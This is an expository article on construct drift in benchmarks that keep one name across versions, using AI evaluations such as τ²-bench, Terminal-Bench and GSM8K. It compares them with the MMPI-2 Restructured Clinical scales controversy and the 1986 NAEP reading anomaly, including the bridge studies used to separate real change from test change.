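# Construct drift in AI evaluations that keep their names while their content changes

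## What it means for a test to keep its name and change its content

Construct drift is a change in what a test measures from one version to the next under the same name. The term comes from an argument among psychologists over the scales of a personality inventory, the MMPI-2, but the same thing happens in artificial intelligence. Developers and outside researchers judge AI models largely by their scores on evaluations, also called benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many benchmarks keep one name for years while their maintainers fix faulty questions, add harder ones, rewrite the marking code or give the models better tools. A trend in scores across these versions reflects changes in both the models and the test, and the trend alone does not show how much each contributed.

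### What goes into a score

A construct is the ability or tendency that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning, coding skill or a habit of refusing harmful requests. Nobody can observe it directly. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People usually read that score as a measure of how well the model reasons, not just how well it answers those 500 questions. Validity is whether that reading is justified.

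To turn a construct into a score, evaluators choose the items, the scoring rule, and the elicitation. An item is a single question or task. The scoring rule determines how an answer becomes a score, whether by unit tests for code, an answer key, a human grader, or another model acting as judge. Elicitation is how the evaluator runs the model, including the prompt, the tools, the limits on time and text, the number of attempts, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps.

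*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Whether the model has a calculator is a matter of elicitation. GSM8K's creators gave their own model one so that arithmetic slips would not be mistaken for failures of reasoning. An evaluator who leaves it out uses the same items and scoring rule but may well get a different score.

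A score depends on the model, the items, the scoring rule and the form of elicitation, so changing any of the last three can change the score even when the model stays the same. Even the wording of an item matters. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model rewrites a benchmark problem without changing its correct answer, and the model under test then answers both versions. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average can stay the same even when many individual results change.

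*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on elicitation and scoring. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, whereas HELM, an older collection of results, had included some. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of results ranked the models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. On four others, which used free-form answers scored by exact match, the correlation was 0.25, probably because HELM's worked examples had shown models how to format their answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

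Desai and colleagues' result on scoring rests on far more data. They asked whether two benchmarks rank models more alike when they measure the same concept or when they share an answer format and scoring rule. When they sorted formats into three types, a shared format predicted about twice as much similarity as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they used only two types, benchmarks judged by a model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted any extra similarity. A maintainer who replaces an answer key with a model judge to make marking easier may therefore also change how the benchmark ranks models.

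### The kinds of change

Revisions under an unchanged name fall into a few types:

- Items repaired: an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line work, found 28 defects in its tasks, and version 2.1 corrects them, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026).
- Items replaced: a mathematics test drops 100 questions whose answers have leaked online and takes in 100 new ones.
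- Items added: a test made of short coding problems gains a set of day-long projects.
- Scoring changed: release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, altered the marking criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks and left the airline's database and policy alone, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents.
- Elicitation changed: the tasks stay the same, but each model now gets a search tool and three attempts where it used to get one.
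- Components reweighted: *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which grades benchmarks themselves on several indicators, re-estimates the weight of each indicator with every new snapshot of data.

Some revisions on this list do not produce construct drift. Longer sums make an arithmetic test harder, but it still measures arithmetic. Turning half the sums into word problems means the test also measures reading, yet the average score may not change if the word problems are easy. Difficulty and construct can change separately, so a shift in the average is not enough to identify which one changed. Removing a broken item usually brings the test closer to the construct its makers intended, but it still creates a break in any trend that spans the repair.

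A test can also come to measure something else even if nobody edits it. This can happen through contamination, when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are stable and it passes every internal check, but the top models are the ones that trained on the site, so the ranking reflects memory of particular solutions. This has probably happened to some extent with GSM8K. Models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has likely contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores.

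The other main route is saturation, when the best models score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them. Any remaining differences in their scores may reflect little more than formatting slips and luck on items with wrong answer keys. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text. By 2023 it did not separate several versions of GPT, yet safety researchers were still using it widely after 2024. They also point to rising average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Finding out whether the models have improved or the questions have leaked requires looking at the results item by item.

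Tests of agents can also change because their tasks run on real software. Of the 28 defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 appeared only after release, when packages that the tasks depend on changed or disappeared, even though the text of those tasks stayed the same.

### Splitting a gain between the model and the test

Suppose model A scored 60 on version 1 of a test, and a year later model B scores 66 on version 2. The chart shows a gain of 6 points. Then someone runs A on version 2, and it scores 52. A itself has not changed, so the revision alone cost it 8 points, and B's lead over A on the same test is 14. Write S₂(B) for B's score on version 2, and so on:

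S₂(B) − S₁(A) = [S₂(B) − S₂(A)] + [S₂(A) − S₁(A)]

66 − 60 = 14 + (−8)

The first bracket is the model gain and the second is the change in the test. The models improved fairly fast, but progress looked slow because the test had become harder.

The arithmetic is always correct because S₂(A) cancels, but the second bracket can be misinterpreted. The −8 is the effect of the revision on A. Calling it the effect of the revision in general assumes that B would also have lost 8 points, which means B would have scored 74 on version 1. B might instead have scored 68, and the only way to find out is to run B on version 1.

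| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Model B, if the revision affects both alike | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| Model B, if it does not | 68 | 66 | −2 |

In the last row, B leads A by 8 points on version 1 and by 14 on version 2. Both leads are correct. The 6-point difference arises because the revision suits B better than A, so it cannot be attributed to the model or the test alone.

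Which lead to trust more depends on why the revision affected the two models differently. If version 1 had leaked into A's training data, A's score of 60 was too high, and 14 is the better estimate of progress. Version 2 may instead have added tasks that need a web browser, which B's developer had trained B to use. In that case, the two versions measure partly different things, and the size of the gain depends on which construct one cares about.

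τ²-bench kept its name when release 1.0.0 changed its marking criteria. Its maintainers provide a command that applies the new criteria to old recordings of agents at work, so the agents' behaviour is the same and only the scoring rule differs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that rescoring four older sets of airline recordings this way changed the results of 77 of 800 simulated conversations, some in each direction. Score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points depending on the model, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A correction based on the model that lost most would be wrong by 9.5 points for the model that gained most. The release notes listed the task fixes but included no warning that old and new scores might not be comparable.

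Re-grading can also introduce its own errors. When the same command was run on four recordings from a closely related type of agent, it misread how the agent had worked and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them (a later release also gave warnings). An error that large is easy to spot, but a 3-point error would probably be mistaken for a real effect.

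Other revisions do less damage. The order of 19 agents barely changed between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Individual scores did shift, though, and *Benchmarks as Software* warns that comparisons between agents with similar scores can depend on the version. Stable rankings are therefore more useful for choosing among today's agents than for drawing a trend line, which uses the scores themselves.

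*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that adding a new result to an old ranking assumes the revision affected every system similarly. Maintainers who want continuity should therefore run several systems on both versions to check this. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the order holds, they can present the two versions as one linked series, along with the evidence for the link. Statistical linking methods, which express scores from one version on the scale of another, start from the same idea.

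### The jingle fallacy

Taking two things to be the same because they share a name is a mistake that psychologists have called the jingle fallacy for over a century. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, traces the term to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1904 quoted a Professor Aikins on it. Thorndike's example was "college student", which covers full-time and part-time students, first-years and graduates, and people in residence and on extension courses. Because the words sound the same each time, readers treat them as one concept when there is, in Kelley's phrase, "merely a verbal resemblance". Kelley added the opposite error, the jangle fallacy, in which two names make one thing look like two. His example was school achievement and intelligence, because he estimated that tests of the two measured the same thing to the extent of 90 per cent. Ben Wood,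 another early writer on test scoring, warned against the tendency to "confuse identity of name with identity of function", according to *Thorndike's Scaling vs. Wood's Scoring*.

Reading tests are a modern example. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (Lee, Godwin and colleagues, 2024) examines two standard tests that are both called measures of reading comprehension. In the group's earlier studies of adults, scores on the two correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15. Differences between the tests could explain this. One uses only non-fiction passages, read silently, and college students in earlier research got 44 to 47 per cent of its questions right without seeing the passages, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The other mixes fiction, non-fiction and single sentences, and has people read partly aloud to an examiner. Some of the gap may be noise, since the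 second test was also unreliable in this study, and unreliability weakens a test's correlation with any other measure.

AI safety benchmarks show a similar pattern. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by concept, those for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often ranked models in unrelated orders, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. As Desai and colleagues note, this does not prove that the tests are bad, because bias may be several things that have little to do with one another. But a reader who sees "bias" on two charts has no reason to assume they show the same quantity. Construct drift is the jingle fallacy over time, and it is probably easier to fall into, since two versions of a benchmark often share a leaderboard as well as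 a name.

An evaluator can't be certain whether a test's construct has drifted unless the first version made clear what it was supposed to measure, and benchmark papers often don't. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The coding involved judgement, and reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. For benchmarks that improve on an older one, Bean and colleagues recommend documenting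 what changed and reporting results on both.

### Who relies on the trends

Forecasters depend most openly on benchmark results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited evidence of the kind used to predict AI progress and called benchmark results "versioned events, not timeless labels". Of the 71 pieces of evidence, 52 came from version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate how long a task AI systems can complete. That share applies only to the audit, but if forecasts rely this heavily on one set of measurements, revising it could shift many of them at once.

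Regulators also use benchmark scores in their assessments, as Desai and colleagues note, and developers rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. Jiang and colleagues call evaluations the primary evidence for deploying generative AI in high-stakes settings. An error like the one in the worked example can do harm in these decisions. If a test for dangerous capabilities becomes harder between two models, the second can score the same as the first despite being considerably more capable, and the developer may release it with the precautions that suited the first.

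## The MMPI-2 scales and the origin of the term "construct drift"

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley published it in the early 1940s, and a second edition, the MMPI-2, followed in 1989. People taking the MMPI-2 mark each of 567 statements true or false, and their answers count towards scales such as Depression, Hysteria and Schizophrenia. In 2003 Auke Tellegen and colleagues introduced rebuilt versions of eight of these scales, the Restructured Clinical (RC) scales. The term "construct drift" dates from 2006, when the psychologist David Nichols used it in *The Trials of Separating Bath Water From Baby* to describe something he thought had gone wrong in the rebuilding.

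### Why the original scales overlapped

To build a scale, Hathaway and McKinley compared the answers of patients with a particular diagnosis to those of people without any diagnosis, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. The same statement could end up on several scales because patients with different diagnoses share many complaints, such as worry, low mood and poor concentration.

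Nichols counts 259 items on the eight scales that Tellegen's group later rebuilt, and 101 of them belong to more than one scale. Hypochondriasis and Hysteria share 20 items. Psychasthenia, an old term for anxious and obsessive states, shares 17 with Schizophrenia. In a sample of more than 52,000 patients, pairs of the eight scales had an average correlation of 0.59. A high score on one scale was good evidence that something was wrong with a patient but much weaker evidence of what.

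The content within each scale was mixed too. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Restructured Clinical Scales of the MMPI–2* (Simms, Casillas and colleagues, 2005) points out that the 60 items of the Hysteria scale fall into two groups, one about bodily symptoms and one in which people present themselves as sociable and well adjusted. A moderately high score can come from either group or from both.

Psychologists disagree about whether this mixture is a fault, and much of the later dispute stems from that disagreement. Nichols argued that a clinical scale should mix symptoms because the illness it measures does. Depression, for example, involves slow thinking, poor sleep and weight change as well as sadness, and two patients can have it with different symptoms. Tellegen's group wanted each scale to measure one thing. The MMPI-2's editors had mostly left the mixture alone in 1989 because they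 wanted the existing MMPI research to remain usable.

### How Tellegen's group built the new scales

The work took four steps:

1. The group built a measure of general distress, which they named Demoralization. They started from the items of the Depression and Psychasthenia scales, used a statistical method that finds items whose answers rise and fall together, and then added items from elsewhere in the test. The first version had 23 items.
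2. They added those 23 items to each clinical scale in turn and ran the same kind of analysis on the combined set. They removed the items that grouped with Demoralization. From the groups that were left, they chose one as the scale's "distinctive substantive core".
3. They picked a few items to represent each core, which they called a seed scale. An item had to correlate more highly with its parent scale than with any other clinical scale. After some refinement, the eight seeds averaged seven items each.
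4. They searched all the items of the MMPI-2 for additions. Roughly, a new item had to correlate strongly enough with its own seed and weakly enough with all the others. A round of case-by-case adjustments followed.

The finished scales average 21 items, so step 4 added about two thirds of their content. According to Nichols, this is the step that caused the drift. Any item reflects several things about the person who answers it, but the two rules in step 4 controlled only how the item related to the seeds. Suppose a seed measures excitement and racing thoughts. The search finds more statements that excitable people agree with, and several of these are also about picking fights. No other seed measures hostility, so the rules don't screen these statements out. Such extra content would do little harm if it varied at random from item to item, but when many of the new items share it, the scale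 begins to measure something its developers didn't choose.

The clearest example is RC9, the successor to the Hypomania scale. Its seed items cover familiar signs of mania, including excitement and grandiosity, but as many as a quarter of its 28 final items suggest hostility or intimidation, and seven also belong to the MMPI-2's Aggressiveness scale. Only one of the old Hypomania scale's 46 items appeared on either of two scales for aggression and hostility. The correlation with Aggressiveness rose from 0.53 for the old scale to 0.66 for RC9. The shared items automatically account for some of that rise, but they are also the change Nichols objects to. He expects RC9 to miss manic patients who are not hostile and to flag hostile people who are not manic.

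The evidence of drift is weaker for RC7, which replaced Psychasthenia. Four of its 24 items also appear on an anger scale and only two on an anxiety scale. Its average correlation with about nine measures of anger and hostility is 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the old scale. Nichols also proposes testing for drift by analysing the finished scales again to see whether the seed content still dominates. He found no such check in the 2003 manual.

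### How much of the old scales survived

Across the eight new scales, 81 of 168 items (48 per cent) come from the matching parent scale. The share ranges from 8 of 28 items on RC9 to 13 of 17 on RC6, the successor to Paranoia. Nichols argues that a scale can hardly contain the core of its parent when most of its items come from elsewhere. That doesn't quite follow, since two entirely different sets of sums can both measure arithmetic. A low share is a reason to look for drift, but the correlations are better evidence of whether it happened.

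Nichols's comparison with milder revisions is more persuasive. He deleted various sets of troublesome items from the old scales and calculated two average correlations in the same large sample of patients. The first, among the eight scales, should be low if they measure different things. The second, between each revised scale and its original, should be high if the revised scale still measures what the original did.

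| Version of the scales | Average correlation among the scales | Average correlation with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical scales | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Without 37 items that mainly reflect general distress | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Without 35 items that appear on three or more scales | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Without either set (62 items) | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Without all 101 shared items | 0.29 | 0.74 |
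| RC scales | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Deleting 37 items made the scales about as distinct as the RC scales while preserving far more continuity with the originals. The comparison makes deletion look somewhat better than it is, because a shortened scale is bound to correlate with the longer scale it came from, and deletion leaves in place the mixed content that Tellegen's group also wanted to fix. RC3 also lowers the RC scales' average correlation with the originals, which would be about 0.80 without it.

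### From Hysteria to Cynicism

RC3 is the successor to the Hysteria scale. Five of its 15 items come from that scale, and 12 also appear on the existing MMPI-2 Cynicism scale. In the large patient sample, RC3 correlates 0.93 with Cynicism and 0.01 with Hysteria. The 12 shared items partly explain the high correlation with Cynicism, but the near-zero correlation with Hysteria is remarkable for a scale that supposedly restructures it.

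The explanation is that the group kept only the half of the old scale in which people express a trusting, rather naive view of others. They dropped the bodily complaints because another new scale, RC1, already covered them, as Simms and colleagues explain. *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (University of Minnesota Press, 2015) describes the core of RC3 as these naivety items with the scoring reversed. Answers that used to raise a person's Hysteria score now lower the RC3 score. Among men in the general population, the two scales had a correlation of −0.42.

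A clinician who read a high RC3 score as a sign of hysteria would therefore be badly wrong. Nichols is most concerned about chronic pain and personal injury cases, where psychologists relied on the old scale and no new scale replaces it.

The critics did not agree on what to call this change. *The Deconstruction of the Hy Scale of MMPI–2* (2006), which appeared in the same journal issue as Nichols's article, concludes that RC3 has "drifted" so far that it is a completely different measure. Nichols attributes the change more to "design than drift", because RC3 measures cynicism, which Tellegen's group had chosen as its core.

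### The reply from Tellegen's group

Rouse, Nichols and others later complained that the RC scales correlated only modestly with the old scales they were derived from and largely duplicated other MMPI-2 scales. In 2009, Tellegen, Ben-Porath and Sellbom replied in *Construct Validity of the MMPI-2 Restructured Clinical (RC) Scales* that the RC scales "were not meant to emulate" the overlapping content of the old ones. Each RC scale measures one distinctive component, and a clinician who wants the whole picture should read them together. As a set, they account for most of the variation in each old scale. On this view, much of the information in the old Hysteria score still exists, but a clinician has to look for it in RC1 and RC3 separately.

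They also tested the charge that the RC scales duplicated existing ones. Several of the existing scales the critics had proposed as substitutes were much harder to tell apart from one another than the RC scales were. The RC scales also accounted for several of the old clinical scales better than the substitutes did, and for none of them worse. The critics answered that in five of six cases the substitutes matched the RC scales exactly or came within 0.02 of them.

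Tellegen's group also defended treating Demoralization as a real dimension of emotion that runs through all the clinical scales and deserves its own scale. They based this on research finding that people's moods differ most broadly in how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Nichols accepts that the old scales share a large common factor, which earlier studies of thousands of patients had also found, but he objects that the new measure of it leans too far towards depression. About 40 per cent of its items have depressive content, compared with about 20 per cent in the measures from those earlier studies. Using it to remove the common factor from the Depression scale would then also remove some of the depression. The 2003 manual's data support him, since Demoralization predicted outside ratings of depression slightly better than RC2, the rebuilt Depression scale, did.

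The third part is that the new scales predict specific symptoms better. The manual reported this, and Simms and colleagues tested it on 285 clients of a psychology clinic and 567 military veterans. The RC scales were as internally consistent as the old ones, with 60 per cent fewer items. They also overlapped less, related more clearly to other measures of personality and mental disorder, and added somewhat more to predictions. Nichols thinks such comparisons favour the RC scales, because a scale that measures one thing will nearly always predict a single thing better than a mixed scale will. Simms and colleagues knew of this objection from an earlier version of his critique, so they also compared the two sets of scales on more complex outcomes, including psychiatric diagnoses from structured interviews with the veterans.

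Neither side was fully independent. David Watson, one of Simms's co-authors, had worked with Tellegen to develop the model of mood behind Demoralization, and the test's publisher helped fund their study. James Butcher, one of the critics, had helped write both the MMPI-2 and the content scales that the RC scales were said to duplicate. Still, there is fairly good evidence that the new scales are useful and that they measure different things from the old ones. Simms and colleagues accept both points and warn that clinicians cannot use the two sets interchangeably.

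### Drift in the original, and a new place for Cynicism

All these comparisons use the old scales as the baseline, but the old scales may have drifted too. In *Construct drift in the MMPI‐2 restructured clinical scales*, Bolinskey and Nichols (2011) present further evidence of drift in RC7 and RC9 and add RC4, the successor to Psychopathic Deviate. They also examine how Hathaway and McKinley built the original Psychasthenia scale and suggest that it had drifted from its intended construct. This would fit with the scale's construction, which was something of an exception among the clinical scales because Hathaway and McKinley relied partly on how items correlated with one another, much as Tellegen's group did in step 4.

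If that is right, a low correlation between RC7 and old Psychasthenia could mean that RC7 had moved either away from the intended construct or back towards it. Comparing two versions of a scale can show that they differ, but deciding which is closer to the intended construct requires outside evidence, such as diagnoses.

Later editions of the test gradually removed the link between RC3 and Hysteria. In the MMPI-2-RF, a revision between the second and third editions, RC3 was still one of the Restructured Clinical scales, and Pearson, the test's distributor, defined it as a belief that other people are bad and not to be trusted. The MMPI-3, released in 2020, no longer has RC3. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Scales* (2020) lists Cynicism, with the code CYN, among the scales for externalizing problems, alongside Aggression and Impulsivity. The new code matches the scale's content. Other scales, including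 RC7, have kept their old numbers. The inventory has also kept its name, although Pearson's *MMPI-3 By the Numbers* (2019) lists 72 new and 24 updated items out of 335.

### Whether a deliberate improvement is drift

Nichols uses "construct drift" to mean an unintended change in what a scale measures. He compares a finished scale with the core its developers chose and asks whether it has picked up other content. By that standard, RC9 drifted and RC3 mostly did not, even though RC3 ended up much further from its parent scale.

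Intent matters much less to someone following scores over time. A clinic that recorded Hysteria scores until 2003 and RC3 scores afterwards would have two almost unrelated sets of numbers, however good the reasons for the switch. The broader sense of construct drift does not depend on intent, so it covers both cases and implies no criticism. Nichols himself praises RC8, the successor to the Schizophrenia scale, for covering hallucinations and similar experiences better than any other MMPI-2 scale. Only about a fifth of the old scale's items concerned psychosis. RC8 may well be the better measure of those symptoms, but a patient whose illness shows mainly as apathy and withdrawal could score high on the old scale and low on the new one.

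Deliberate changes are easier to discover than unintended ones. Tellegen's group could describe the switch to cynicism in their manual because they had decided on it. The hostility in RC9 went unnoticed until someone outside the project examined the finished items.

Applying the term to AI evaluations that change between versions extends Nichols's usage and appears to be new. The closest existing label is probably "evaluation drift", which TAIRC's newsletter article *Version Drift* uses for changes to a test set, a scoring script or an automated judge. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) uses "construct drift" in connection with AI, but for almost the reverse situation, in which an English exam stays the same while the skill it is supposed to predict changes because students now write with AI assistance.

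Nichols's narrower mechanism could easily operate in AI benchmarks too. Maintainers who want a harder test often add only tasks that current models fail. If many of those tasks also require reading a diagram, the benchmark will come to measure vision, although nobody chose the tasks for that purpose.

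## The 1986 reading anomaly in the US National Assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal programme that tests samples of American schoolchildren in reading, mathematics and other subjects. It reports on groups of students, not individuals, and people use it mainly to compare students with those of earlier years. In 1986 its reading scores fell so sharply at two ages that its staff did not believe them. Investigators traced most of the fall to changes in the test, even though the comparison used questions also asked in 1984.

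### The 1984 redesign

NAEP's founders wanted it to report results much like an opinion poll, publishing individual questions with the percentage of students who answered each correctly, rather than scores (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Testing began in 1969, and the first reading test followed in 1970–71. But readers could make little sense of hundreds of separate percentages, and NAEP could not reuse a question after publishing it. Averages for a topic therefore covered different questions from one round to the next, and the stock of unpublished early questions kept shrinking.

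The Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the contract in 1983 and redesigned the assessment. From 1984 it reported results on a scale from 0 to 500, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate students' ability from their answers and the difficulty of the questions. Haertel calls this a move from objectives to constructs. Each question had previously been interesting in itself, but now it was an interchangeable indicator of an underlying ability such as reading. ETS could now replace questions and still continue a trend, as long as each question worked the same way wherever it appeared.

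ETS also changed the booklets. It sorted the questions into blocks, put two or three blocks in each booklet, and varied the combinations so that every block came early in some booklets and late in others. Students in the same room received different booklets, whereas previously the whole room had worked through one booklet, in some subjects at a pace set by a tape recording. ETS kept a smaller testing programme that used the old procedures so that it could compare new results with those from the 1970s.

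### A fall that nobody believed

Between 1984 and 1986, average reading scores fell among 17-year-olds, fell by less among 9-year-olds, and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, Rothman (1988) reports that NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called the drops "unbelievable". Lapointe argued that if they were real, everyone would already have noticed that the country had a reading problem. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline, and the results for 13-year-olds and for other subjects looked normal. Staff considered many explanations, including the Challenger space shuttle explosion on a day of testing, but none explained the drops.

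ETS's own technical review was more useful for what it excluded. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment itself, and they had no way to estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. There were several:

- Order and context: questions from 1984 appeared at different points in the booklets and next to different material.
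- Booklet design: ETS's plan combined blocks from different subjects in some booklets, which left fewer questions per subject for each student. ETS abandoned this arrangement in 1988.
- Calendar: Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, describes a move from three testing periods in the school year to one in the spring. Outside reviewers later found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 test.
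- Students: the definition of who belonged to each age group changed, and the grades sampled alongside them went from 4, 8 and 12 to 3, 7 and 11.
- Background questions: students had to answer more questions about themselves.

Most of these changes would count as changes in elicitation if the test-taker were an AI model. For example, a passage that opened a booklet in 1984 might come near the end in 1986, when slower readers were tired or short of time. If the statistical model assumes that position makes no difference, the extra wrong answers will lower its estimates of reading ability. Haertel attributes much of the anomaly to this kind of error, but adds that nobody may ever fully understand the anomaly.

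### Jeanne Chall's dissent

The Education Department appointed a 15-member panel, chaired by Haertel, to investigate. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most members agreed with ETS that achievement had not really dropped. They also noticed that the gap between strong and weak students was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, which ETS had missed by concentrating on averages. The panel suggested that the earlier date and the additional background questions had hurt weaker students most and pulled down the average.

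The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. States had recently tightened their graduation requirements, which might have temporarily increased the number of dropouts. Those students would probably have scored poorly, so their absence would have raised the average for 17-year-olds.

Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed with the rest of the panel, arguing that the declines were real and that changes in teaching had caused them. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and she thought this might have harmed the weakest 9-year-olds. Her account fits the wider gap between strong and weak readers. Haertel replied that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large one in two years. The phonics explanation also fits the age pattern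 poorly, because the 17-year-olds, whose scores fell most, had learned to read about a decade earlier.

### The 1988 bridge study

In 1988, NAEP ran a bridge study, giving the 1984 and 1986 versions to equivalent groups of students at the same time. Any difference between the groups' scores, apart from chance, would then come from the revision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that students averaged 290 on the old version in 1984 and 280 on the new version in 1986. In 1988, equivalent groups average 290 on the old version and 282 on the new one, so the revision lowers scores by 8 points. The 1986 students would then have averaged about 288 on the old version, so only 2 points of the 10-point fall would be a real decline. This assumes that the revision affected students in 1986 and 1988 equally. NAEP had to make that assumption because it could not test the 1986 students again at the same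 age. AI evaluators can avoid it by running an old model on both versions, as long as its developer keeps the model available.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). It concluded that the large declines first reported probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) was more cautious, saying that the drop resulted "in part" from changes in the order and context of the questions.

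Chall was therefore right that reading had declined, but probably wrong about how much. The recovery by 1988 also counts against her explanation, because schools were unlikely to have reversed their teaching methods in two years. It counts somewhat against the panel's idea that the 1984 scores were inflated. Zwick and her colleagues did not fully understand even the small decline that remained, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its published trend. In the trend that Education Week (1990) reported, students aged 9 and 17 read better in 1988 than in 1971, and 13-year-olds read about as well.

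The result for 13-year-olds deserves more attention than it received. The original figures showed a slight rise, but the bridge study found a slight decline, so the revision seems to have raised scores a little at that age while lowering them at the other two. Lapointe had treated the 13-year-olds' normal-looking scores as evidence that the other scores were wrong. A small rise on its own would have given little reason for doubt. NAEP's staff found the problem because two of the changes were too big to believe, and that kind of check would not catch an error of a few points.

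### "Do not change the measure"

Zwick and her colleagues ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. ETS's new contract already required it to field-test design changes extensively before adopting them.

Haertel credits the rule to Albert Beaton and quotes his next sentence, in which Beaton called following it precisely "impossible in actual practice". NAEP had been rearranging and reformatting its questions ever since it began measuring trends. Zwick explained in 1992 that there were good reasons to keep making changes. Schools teach new things and testing methods improve, so a test that never changes gradually stops measuring what students are supposed to learn.

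NAEP dealt with this by running two series. The smaller programme that ETS had kept in 1984 became the Long-Term Trend, which stayed almost the same through the 1990s. The larger one, main NAEP, could change. Until 1988 the two shared a scale, and their reports showed a single trend line. Then the National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988 to set NAEP's policy, introduced new content plans for mathematics in 1990 and reading in 1992. The new reading test used naturally occurring texts, and students spent well over half their time writing answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The changes were so large that main NAEP needed new scales and trend lines.

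| | Long-Term Trend | Main NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Ages 9, 13 and 17 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Start of reading trend | 1971 | 1992 |
| Start of mathematics trend | 1973 | 1990 |
| Content | Objectives from 1979–80 for reading and 1981–82 for mathematics | Plans that the board updates |

Where main NAEP and Long-Term Trend cover the same years, their trends do not quite match. One reason is that main NAEP samples students by grade and Long-Term Trend samples them by age. Nine-year-olds are not all in the same grade, so if more children started school late, scores by age could fall while scores by grade held steady. The content also differs. Haertel cites a 2006 comparison in which Dickinson and colleagues found that main NAEP questions more often required complex thinking and that the two tests were not interchangeable. Haertel also judged from the published questions that many Long-Term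 Trend items for 9-year-olds suit third grade better than fourth. Both trends could therefore be accurate if students improved at basic skills but not at harder ones.

The two series have shown broadly similar trends. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9 and 13-Year-Olds* (2026) notes that both show declines since 2012 that steepened after the pandemic. This is fairly strong evidence that achievement really fell, since a flaw in one test is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in the other. The evidence for a recent recovery in reading is weaker, because nine-year-olds improved in both reading and mathematics on the Long-Term Trend, but fourth-graders improved only in mathematics on main NAEP.

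### The parallel run in 2004

By 2004 even the Long-Term Trend needed revising. The law required accommodations for students with disabilities and for those still learning English, and some of the material was old. NAEP replaced reading passages, ended the tape recordings, removed "I don't know" as an answer choice and reorganised the booklets so that each student worked on one subject. This time it tested separate groups under the old and new procedures in the same school year. Haertel gives the reading results for 9-year-olds:

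| Point in the distribution | Old procedure | New procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |

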